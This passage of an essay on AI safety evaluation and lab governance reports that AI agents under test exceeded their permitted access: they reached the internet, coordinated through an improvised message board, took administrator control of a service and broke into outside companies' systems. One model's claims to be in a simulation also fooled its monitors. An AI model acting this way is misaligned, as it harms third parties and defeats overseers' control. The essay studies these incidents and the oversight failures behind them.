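By 2026, some outside testers told Axios that they too now got days instead of weeks to test a model. In-house teams also had more models to test. Anthropic published four cards in about eight weeks: Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (one card for both) on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June, and Opus 5 on 24 July. The AI Security Institute's deepest round of testing takes several weeks for one model, so an evaluation team can keep up only by testing several models at once or by doing less for some of them. Anthropic judged that neither Opus 4.8 nor Sonnet 5 was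 more capable than its strongest existing models, which is a good reason to test them less if the judgement is right.

A late checkpoint cuts into retesting time the most. Suppose a company schedules a release for 40 days after the evaluators expect to receive a checkpoint. Setup and elicitation take 7 days, the main tests 10, the developers' challenge 4, the fix 5, and the report and decision 4. These 30 days leave 10 for retesting. If the checkpoint arrives L days late and nothing else changes, the evaluators have 10 − L days to retest.

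| Checkpoint arrives | Days left for retesting | What fits, at the AI Security Institute's pace |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 10 | A standard round, with manual work |
| 4 days late | 6 | Automated tests and a few manual checks |
| 7 days late | 3 | Automated tests only |
| 10 days late | 0 | Nothing |

A 7-day delay is less than a fifth of the schedule, but it uses up 70% of the retesting time and leaves only three days. Some tests don't fit in that time. The runs in which Claude models attacked real organisations each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. A team can run many copies of such a test at once, but in three days it could run the longest only twice in succession, with almost no time to read the results in between.

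The shortage of time also affects the choice of fix. With three days left, nobody wants to retrain the model, because a retrained model needs a full set of tests. A filter or a new system prompt looks much more attractive, whether or not it deals with the cause.

### The Hugging Face incident

Evaluators also need a safe place to run their tests, and they share responsibility for it with other staff. Evaluators choose the test, infrastructure engineers maintain the computers, and security staff watch for intruders. In the summer of 2026, a warning got lost among these groups at OpenAI.

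The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face that July were being tested on ExploitGym, with safeguards switched off as part of elicitation. OpenAI later found that restoring the instructions and software from one of its products could cut a model's tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its previous level. The models under test were therefore far more dangerous than they would have been in a product, and OpenAI was relying on the test environment to contain them.

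Staff had at least three warnings before the agents attacked Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a shared internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. Security staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. The staff then rebuilt the service and closed the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

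Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were probably responsible until after a new alert on 19 July and another day of investigation.

People at OpenAI had found the danger by late May, and others found it again in June. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. They seem to have treated the crash as an ordinary security breach. An alignment researcher who had seen the messages might have asked why models that were supposed to work alone were helping each other get around their restrictions, and whether it was wise to restart them.

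OpenAI accepts much of this in its own account. It now says that agents' behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incident, and that responding may take specialists from several teams. It is less consistent about blame. Its blog post says some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, while its technical report says they "could have". There is also little independent evidence on whether OpenAI should have responded earlier. It asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and all three warnings came before then.

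OpenAI had systems that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, so the estimate may make them look better than they are.

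OpenAI has promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to such warnings, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the staff on call could let the run continue while the alert's meaning was unclear. However, the June alert, which concerned scanning inside the research network, might not have been severe enough for the new rule to apply.

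To follow a rule about stopping, staff also need to know what is running. OpenAI's staff had reported by 23 July that all work involving the family of models behind the attack was shut down, but they found another checkpoint from the family on 29 July. The company is building tools to find and halt evaluations across all its systems.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Irregular, an outside partner, built the test environments for Anthropic's models. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they could get online without breaking out of the environments, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed until Anthropic searched its transcripts in July 2026.

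Either company could have caught the mistake. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped, and that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. But when two organisations can each check something, each can easily assume that the other has done it. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security drive in April, but it admits that the drive missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

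Anthropic's first search for incidents, which covered about 141,000 test runs and found three, was also incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the company found a batch that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, in which an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic did not know about this when it published that model's system card in February. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that an initial scan had picked out, and found nothing else as serious.

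The office of US Representative Casar objected in a letter that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. The record so far supports the objection. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search that found the first three incidents, and Anthropic found the fourth because it was preparing material for an outside reviewer. The company has also missed other gaps in its monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report disclosed one in a classifier (an automatic filter) for chemical and biological risks that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

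In July, Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. How a company classifies an incident determines who has to fix it. Operational failures go to the people who configure test environments, and misaligned models go back to the people who train them. If Anthropic had kept its July description, the people who train its models might have concluded that they had little to fix.

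Better monitoring will catch some of these cases. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in the company's tests. Its new monitors for reviewing models' reasoning afterwards would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they too accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation.

Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. It now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default, tell the model which systems are off limits, make sure each exercise has a solution, and monitor runs live. It also asks them to check the test environment's configuration before every evaluation. But its rules don't name anyone at Anthropic who must confirm that the partner has done this check, so the two companies could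 misunderstand each other in the same way again.

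## Who decides when an evaluation finds a problem

Evaluators rarely decide what happens to a model. They report a finding, and someone more senior weighs it against the launch date, the cost of a fix and the progress of competitors. How much the finding counts depends on the powers the company has given the evaluators, or the officer or committee that represents them.

### Five degrees of authority

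Suppose an evaluator thinks a model needs two more weeks of testing before launch. If she can only advise, she sends a memo, and the executive in charge may approve the launch without reading it. If she has a right to be heard, he has to receive her report before deciding, though he can then ignore it. If she can delay the launch until she gets an answer, he has to respond to her objection. If she has a veto, she can stop the launch. If she has a right of appeal, she can take the dispute to the board of directors after the executive rules against her.

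The power to delay a launch may suit evaluators better than a veto. Someone who can block a very valuable launch will come under heavy pressure not to, and a company will be tempted to give that power to someone senior who has other reasons to want the launch. A power to delay only forces the executive in charge to give reasons for launching under his own name, even if they are bad. If they are good, he loses only a day or two.

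A right to appeal to the board is of little use without some power to delay the release. Most boards meet a few times a year, and a company can release several models between meetings, so customers could be using a model before the directors have read the complaint about it.

If executives overrule their evaluators and nobody records it, the board can't tell how often this happens, and nobody can check later whether the evaluators were right.

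### What the frameworks promise

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, test results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. A Safeguards Report covers the planned protections and the risk that would remain. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or recommend stronger ones. The group sends its recommendations to the chief executive or someone he designates, who makes every final decision and can accept the remaining risk.

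Formally, the group can only advise, and it has no guaranteed right to be heard. The framework lets leadership decide without the group's participation, so that the group can't "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms. If a member kept recommending delays, leadership could wait for that member's term to end.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse those decisions. But the framework doesn't give the Safety Advisory Group a right to appeal to the board when leadership overrules it, so the directors have to notice the dispute themselves.

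OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. The company also promises to publish its reasons for major deployments. But its decision rules don't require leadership to record why it departs from a recommendation. Outsiders could spot an override only if OpenAI published the recommendation alongside the decision.

OpenAI has been rewriting this framework since August 2026, and its more recent statements are less definite about the group's role. In November, OpenAI said that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release, and that the resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This may only mean that there are now more reviews than one committee can handle, but it could also mean that some important decisions no longer reach the group.

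Anthropic's policy gave more power to one person. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026, kept the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving decisions on training and deployment. On paper, this gave the officer a veto. However, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found it unclear whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to check other people's. Anthropic didn't settle the question when it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, in October 2024. He was well able to judge technical findings, but he also had a stake in the research that produced the models.

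Anthropic's evaluators had much less power than the officer. Under the same version, as METR quotes it, the company asked internal teams for feedback on each report, which could inform the decision "in some circumstances". Staff could also report breaches of the policy anonymously to the officer, and complaints about the officer's own conduct could go to the board. Evaluators could use these two routes if they thought the officer had broken the rules, but not if they thought he had followed them and reached the wrong conclusion.

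Anthropic had a useful way of making disagreement visible. Before a deployment went ahead, the company sent its decision to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with the power to choose some of the company's directors. The trustees also received the safeguards report and the feedback from inside and outside the company, so they could see any objections the company had overruled.

It's harder to tell who decides at Google DeepMind. The February 2025 version of its framework gave examples of the bodies that would review its plans, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. Such a body also had to approve the general release of a model that had reached a dangerous capability level, which gave the councils a formal veto. But Stelling and colleagues found that the company's framework referred only to unspecified "appropriate corporate governance bodies",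 so an evaluator who wanted to object would have to learn from colleagues whom to persuade.

If a model exceeds one of Amazon's critical thresholds, the company's evaluators report this to the senior vice president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel, most of whom have different interests from the evaluators. The senior vice president probably has more to lose from a delay than anyone else at the company. Sending the report to the other two helps because he can't then keep it within his own department. But the finding still goes back to the development team, which applies the safeguards to its own model.

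Some smaller developers promise their boards a larger role. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, requires its engineers to tell the leadership and the board immediately if a model passes a set performance level. As Stelling and colleagues point out, companies may find such promises easier to make if they don't expect to have to keep them soon.

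### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They scored each company on each criterion, from 0% if its framework did not mention the practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and gave their reasoning for all 780 scores. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher initially assessed the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

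Anthropic came first overall with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, against a median of 18%. A company that copied the best commitment any competitor had made on each criterion would score 54% overall and 75% for governance, where the median was 20%. Companies therefore have less excuse for weak governance than for weak tests, since they could copy much better rules from each other without any scientific advance.

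Several of the governance criteria deal with people who can challenge management or check its work:

| Company | Governance overall | Challenge to management | Executive risk officer | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 35% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Amazon | 21% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |
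| Median of all twelve | 20% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 10% or less |

Most of the companies did much better on explaining how they decide whether to release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. But few have given anyone the job of arguing against the decision. All twelve scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

These scores measure what a company has promised, and the authors acknowledge that a promise may be badly designed or broken. OpenAI received 90% for having an advisory committee, even though leadership can decide without it. A company may also do more than it writes down. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came second on governance with 38%. The Anthropic scores are for version 2.2 and don't cover the policy that replaced it.

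### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide these powers among three "lines of defence". The managers who run a business are responsible for controlling its risks. A separate risk or compliance department sets limits and challenges the managers' judgement. Internal auditors, who answer to the board, check whether the managers and the risk department are doing their jobs.

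In an AI company organised this way, the development team would be responsible for the risks of the model it trains. The evaluators would work in the risk department, alongside whoever could delay or stop a launch. The auditors would review past launches rather than test models. They might pick ten and check whether the evaluators got the time they asked for, whether their findings reached the decision-maker unchanged, and whether the company met the conditions it had set for release.

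No company in the study had a central department coordinating all its AI risk management. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's existing audit procedures. OpenAI's head of safety reports to a research executive, which makes the separation between safety and research less clear.

But three lines of defence can still fail. British banks had them before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013, a UK parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that the system had failed partly because banks had blurred the boundaries between the lines, and because the staff who brought in revenue had far more status than those who checked them. AI companies could easily repeat this, since the researchers who train the best models have the most prestige and are the hardest to replace. Managers may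 also take less care if they assume another department will catch their mistakes.

This arrangement is weakest when nothing prompts a decision. People know when to object to a public launch because it has a date, but internal use can spread gradually between teams. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. These would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's rules through technical monitoring and human review. The company would also decide in advance which employees could use its most advanced models, and would write a system card before deploying a model internally.

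The Hugging Face attack makes this proposal look prescient, since the models that carried it out were being tested inside OpenAI. OpenAI now reviews models before using them internally, which covers part of the proposal. Unlike a single review, a dedicated body could notice when a model approved for one purpose was being used for others. But it would add another group to a company where warnings had already got lost between groups, so it would need a clear right to stop a model's use without first finding out whose job that was.

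### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3, which Stelling and colleagues say removed the company's unilateral commitments to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

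A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while the others carry on, less careful companies may end up with the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues also credit Anthropic with explaining itself at length, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind weakened some of their commitments without clear justification.

Still, the change gives evaluators' findings less authority, even if the evaluators keep the same place in the company. Under the old rule, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards was supposed to stop training, whatever anyone thought of the competition. Under the new rule, someone has to judge how far ahead the company is, and evaluators have no special knowledge of that.

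Version 2.2 required the board to approve changes to the policy and the company to consult the trust. The directors therefore presumably approved this change. Appealing to them offers limited protection, because they can agree with executives to change a rule instead of enforcing it.

OpenAI's framework also lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI may do this only if doing so doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, if it publicly discloses the change, and if its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's.

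### OpenAI's training pauses

Before anyone can act on a threshold, someone has to decide whether a model has crossed it. After the Hugging Face attack, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts thought the models involved had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had said in its framework that it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The company didn't answer Fortune's questions about the threshold, but said it was reviewing the incident with oversight from the board's Safety and Security Committee.

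One definition of Critical requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and one of the critics conceded that the flaws used in the attack might not have met that standard. In a similar dispute in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics said OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently over long periods. In both disputes, OpenAI was interpreting its own rules. Its framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, so this advisory body could in principle have a lot of influence by interpreting the rules strictly.

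OpenAI was stricter with its next model, Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level, and it paused any work on the model that didn't meet tighter security requirements. This follows a principle in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its legal duties, which says the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't show that it wasn't. The principle helps evaluators a great deal, because it makes doubt a reason for caution. If OpenAI had applied the principle in July, it would probably have had to treat the models behind the attack as Critical too.

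On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. Many projects stayed on hold until staff had moved them to more secure systems, giving priority to safety and alignment work.

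Sam Altman, the chief executive, publicly explained the pause as part of OpenAI's commitment to intervene when its models' capabilities outpace its safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. This fits the framework, which gives him or his delegate the final decision. Mia Glaese, who oversees both research and safety, told reporters that teams can't continue their work until their training runs meet the new requirements, however long that takes (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the pause or whether anyone opposed it.

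Glaese's role is the best argument for putting safety under a research executive. Research teams had to listen when she told them to stop, because she was also one of their managers. A head of safety in a separate department might have had to persuade her first. But the arrangement works this well only when the executive wants the teams to stop.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a model in training used a misconfiguration to get limited access to the internet. The company says it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The Russian outlet The Insider reports in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

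The Insider also describes a system called the Control Room, which lets OpenAI stop research work across all its infrastructure. Before a model produces any output, the software running it must get permission from the Control Room. If someone has stopped the task, the request fails and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. An AI model monitors each frontier training run and can order a stop. If the Control Room breaks down, all requests fail until it is working again. Any task in which a model works as an agent needs an approved safety case, a written argument that the task is safe enough to run.

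OpenAI has thus let its automated monitors stop something first and have it reviewed afterwards, a power its written rules don't give the Safety Advisory Group. The difference makes sense because stopping one training task for an hour causes little disruption, while an agent attacking another company's computers may do damage before a committee can meet. But a launch can usually wait a few days, so the same default would work there too. The company could hold a release whenever the Safety Advisory Group objected, until leadership had answered the objection in writing.

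### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of a test result stopping a release came at the end of September. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped plans for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI cited the model as one it had held back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

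The finding concerned the model's behaviour, whereas the thresholds in the April 2025 framework concern capabilities. But behaviour matters once a model has reached a dangerous capability level, because OpenAI then has to show that its safeguards are adequate. One way to do this for a model that might cause harm on its own is to argue that it consistently follows instructions, and a model that strays outside its authorised scope undermines that argument. In August, OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for the earlier Astra model, but in September its *Path to Astra* announced that the model had met the threshold for cybersecurity. After that, it would have been hard to defend releasing a successor that failed such tests.

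Who made this decision isn't publicly known either. Under the framework it belonged to Altman or someone he had designated, and the evaluators presumably supplied the evidence. Still, OpenAI's leadership acted on a finding here, and this is stronger evidence that it will do so again than the two pauses are. Those came after models had escaped their restrictions, and one of the escapes had damaged another company, while this decision followed tests of a product that OpenAI wanted to sell.

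Even so, it shows what leadership did when persuaded. The written limits on the Safety Advisory Group matter when the group objects and leadership wants to go ahead. Such disagreements can easily stay inside a company, so a public record of pauses and cancelled launches probably makes decision-makers look more responsive than they are.

### What outside rules require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to prescribing how AI companies should organise themselves. Signing it is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assign responsibility for owning severe risks, supporting and monitoring their management, overseeing that management at board level, and providing assurance that it is adequate. This structure resembles the three lines of defence with a board committee above them.

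The Code also describes an arrangement that will count as compliance, in which the executive responsible for monitoring risk must not also run activities that create it, such as research or product development. OpenAI would struggle to meet this condition if it gave the role to Glaese, whose title covers research as well as safety. It could name someone else or try to show that its own arrangement meets the Code's aims in another way.

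The Code also requires companies to give the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to give evaluators enough time to design, run and analyse their tests. Companies also have to promote a healthy risk culture, in which staff can raise concerns without retaliation. How much time is enough is debatable, but an evaluator who gets a checkpoint three days before launch could at least point to a written commitment.

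California's Senate Bill 53 leaves more to the companies. Large developers must publish a framework that covers how they review their risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model and how their internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. The law doesn't specify who should hold a veto or whom evaluators should report to. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law, as quoted by METR, also requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default.

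A law that holds companies to their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI now offers its *Frontier Governance Framework* under California's law and, in summary form, under the EU Code. Its separate Preparedness Framework sets out its own approach, which in places goes further than the law. A commitment that appears only in the Preparedness Framework is therefore probably harder to enforce. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does commit OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and to record why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable circumstances would invalidate that reasoning. This comes closer to recording a decision properly than anything in the Safety Advisory Group's rules, because a later reader can check whether those circumstances have arisen.

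At the federal level, the companies have only made promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which cannot be enforced in court. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI already has such a committee, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included outside reviews about once a year, though only of whether the company had followed its own procedures. Meta and xAI would have to change more to comply, since neither scored above 10% for board oversight of risk.

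## Working cultures, pressure and the cost of objecting

Evaluators who have a good reporting line and the right to delay a launch can still write a weak report, because they have to keep working with the people a stronger one would annoy. They may also sincerely disagree with those people about what a test result means, and some of what looks like pressure or cowardice from outside begins this way.

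### Different ideas of evidence and success

If a model behaves well in 300 test runs, a developer will probably call the problem fixed. An evaluator may reply that a model that misbehaves in 1% of runs would still pass all 300 about one time in 20. Both positions are reasonable. Developers see hundreds of odd results, most of which turn out to be bugs, and would never finish a model if they investigated every one. Evaluators look for rare events, and a single transcript may be the only evidence available before an accident.

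In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. The company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Its other tests looked good and the users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it despite the testers' concerns. It later called this the wrong decision and said that testers' impressions could in future block a launch even when the measurements looked good.

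Evaluators' success is also harder to see than developers', because everyone can see a launch, while an evaluator's greatest success is an accident that never happens. If a company delays a model by three weeks and nothing goes wrong afterwards, the developers may conclude that the delay was unnecessary, and the evaluators usually can't prove otherwise. Each day of delay also has a definite cost, but nobody can say when the harm it might prevent would occur.

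Loyalty causes the most bitter disagreements. Developers are mostly loyal to their team and company. An evaluator may feel she owes as much loyalty to the public, or to safety researchers at other organisations working on the same danger. Her colleagues may see a conversation with one of those researchers as a leak.

These are only tendencies, and many developers worry about safety too. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff at top AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. One signatory, Jasmine Wang, guessed that they made up 8–10% of all employees at the leading labs, so it is very unlikely that they were all evaluators.

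### Schein's three cultures

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Three Cultures of Management* (1996) that companies contain three occupational cultures that often misunderstand each other. Operators make the product or run the plant. They know that conditions never quite match the design, so they rely on teamwork and unwritten knowledge. Engineers design the systems and prefer solutions that work without people, because people make mistakes. Executives have to keep the company solvent and see much of it through figures. Engineers and executives take many of their assumptions from their professions outside the company, so a chief executive may understand other chief executives better than the operators in his own plant.

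Parts of Schein's account fit an AI lab well. Developers often respond to a misbehaving model by building another automated monitor, as his engineers would. Evaluators who spend days reading transcripts resemble his operators, since they know how the model behaves when conditions don't match the design. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff who had seen agents using an unauthorised message board had this kind of knowledge, but it didn't reach the people in charge of the response.

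Evaluators, like developers, write code and automate their tests, and the two groups have much the same education. Many people do both jobs. An alignment researcher may invent a training method and later test whether it worked, and even without a clash of cultures, she can be reluctant to find that it failed. Several of the executives who decide on safety are also researchers, including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan at Anthropic and Mark Chen at OpenAI. They can understand test results without having them explained, though this may also make them quicker to overrule the people who produced them.

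Schein developed his account from case studies and consulting, so it helps explain a dispute afterwards but doesn't predict how often disputes will occur. He also treats misunderstanding as the main problem, but in an AI lab, evaluators, developers and executives may understand each other and all want the launch to go ahead.

### Studies of evaluators and similar roles

There seems to be no published field study of a safety evaluation team at a leading AI company. The closest research covers the community many evaluators come from, or people who do similar work elsewhere in the technology industry.

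Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community produces and spreads knowledge through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and that the community's moral convictions have become fused with its claims about what is true. The community gives evaluators something like the outside profession that Schein described for engineers and executives. Belonging to it can make them more willing to speak up, because people whose opinion they value will admire them for it. It can also give evaluators at rival companies the same blind spots, so an outside reviewer who learned the subject on the same forums may not notice what the in-house team missed.

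The study doesn't show how evaluators behave at work, and it was written by critics of the community. Members could reply that they argue with one another constantly, often in public.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations who worked on making AI fair, accountable and otherwise responsible. Their companies mostly acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press. Practitioners in product teams often had to justify their work with measures designed for something else, such as clicks or the number of new users, and few of these measures improve when someone prevents a harm.

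Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) found similar problems in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, for which they interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics in industry. Companies put product launches ahead of ethics, which was hard to express in the metrics they rewarded. Frequent reorganisations cut people off from the contacts they needed. Interviewees had few formal powers, so they had to persuade colleagues one at a time. Anyone who raised a problem took a personal risk, which was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

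Safety evaluators at the largest labs are better off in some ways, because they can point to published thresholds and executives read their results. But they face almost the same problem with reorganisations, given how often OpenAI has moved its safety staff.

*Managing Conflict in Software Testing* (Cynthia Cohen and colleagues, 2004) traces conflict between software testers and developers to the testing process, the people and the organisation. Testing comes last, so it loses time whenever development runs late. Testers try to break what developers are trying to make work, and many developers take a report of a fault as criticism of themselves. Disputes also depend on which side has more power in the company. Testers and developers can usually agree on what ordinary software was supposed to do, but there is often no specification for an AI model's behaviour, so evaluators have to argue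 about whether something is a fault as well as whether it happened.

| Study | People studied | Design | Relation to safety evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | AI safety community | Analysis of four kinds of activity | Includes many evaluators, but not their work inside companies |
| Rakova and colleagues | Responsible-AI practitioners | 26 interviews, 19 organisations | Similar role, usually with less formal power |
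| Ali and colleagues | AI ethics workers | 25 interviews | Similar role, usually with less formal power |
| Cohen and colleagues | Software testers | Exploratory study of conflicts | Similar position, with clearer standards for a fault |

The interview studies rely on people's accounts of their own jobs, and people who feel ignored may be more eager to talk. The studies can therefore show how warnings fail, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

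### How a report loses strength

Who has the burden of proof can decide a dispute before anyone examines the evidence. Uncertainty favours launch if evaluators have to show that a model is dangerous, and delay if developers have to show that it is safe. OpenAI required evidence of safety when it treated Astra as possibly Critical because it couldn't rule that level out. When nobody has said which rule applies, time pressure tends to put the burden on the evaluators, because the launch date arrives whether or not they have finished.

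Edits can weaken a report without making it false. Suppose an evaluator writes that a model produced a usable attack plan in 6 of 20 attempts. Her manager changes this to "some attempts produced partly usable plans", and the summary for executives says that results were "mixed". The manager and the summary's writer could each defend the change as a way of avoiding alarm. A rule that every version must include the original count, 6 of 20, would prevent most of the damage.

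Andrew Snow and colleagues (2007) measured this sort of distortion among 56 software project managers in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*. Judging by their answers, the managers biased about 60% of their status reports, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. Project managers have more reason than evaluators to make a project look healthy, so the figure is probably too high for evaluators. But evaluators' reports often reach executives through managers like these.

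A report is also more likely to be weakened when more people handle it. If three people each pass it on without weakening it nine times in ten, it arrives intact about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). OpenAI's reporting line, from its risk leaders through Saachi Jain and Mia Glaese to Mark Chen, is roughly this long.

Status affects whose doubts are taken seriously, and computing power is a good measure of status at an AI company. OpenAI's Superalignment team got 1–2% of the company's computing power instead of the promised 20%, according to a New Yorker investigation covered by Tech Brew. A team that has to use up its credibility asking for resources may hesitate to start another dispute over a test result.

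Evaluators and developers who hold shares in the company have the same financial interest in a launch, and a separate reporting line does not change this. One report usually has too little effect on the value of an evaluator's shares to explain much of their behaviour, but the threat of losing the shares altogether is a stronger pressure. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped such agreements after the press reported on them that May, and said it would not take back former employees' vested equity.

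An evaluator who is friends with the developers may soften a finding because she knows who will have to work all weekend to fix it. But friends can also get a warning through when official routes fail. In September 2026, the security researcher Patrick Wardle reported a serious flaw in ChatGPT through OpenAI's official programme, but the report languished. It reached the right engineers only after he contacted the company's chief information security officer and friends who worked there, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times article. Keeping evaluators apart from developers removes both the temptation to soften findings and this informal route for warnings.

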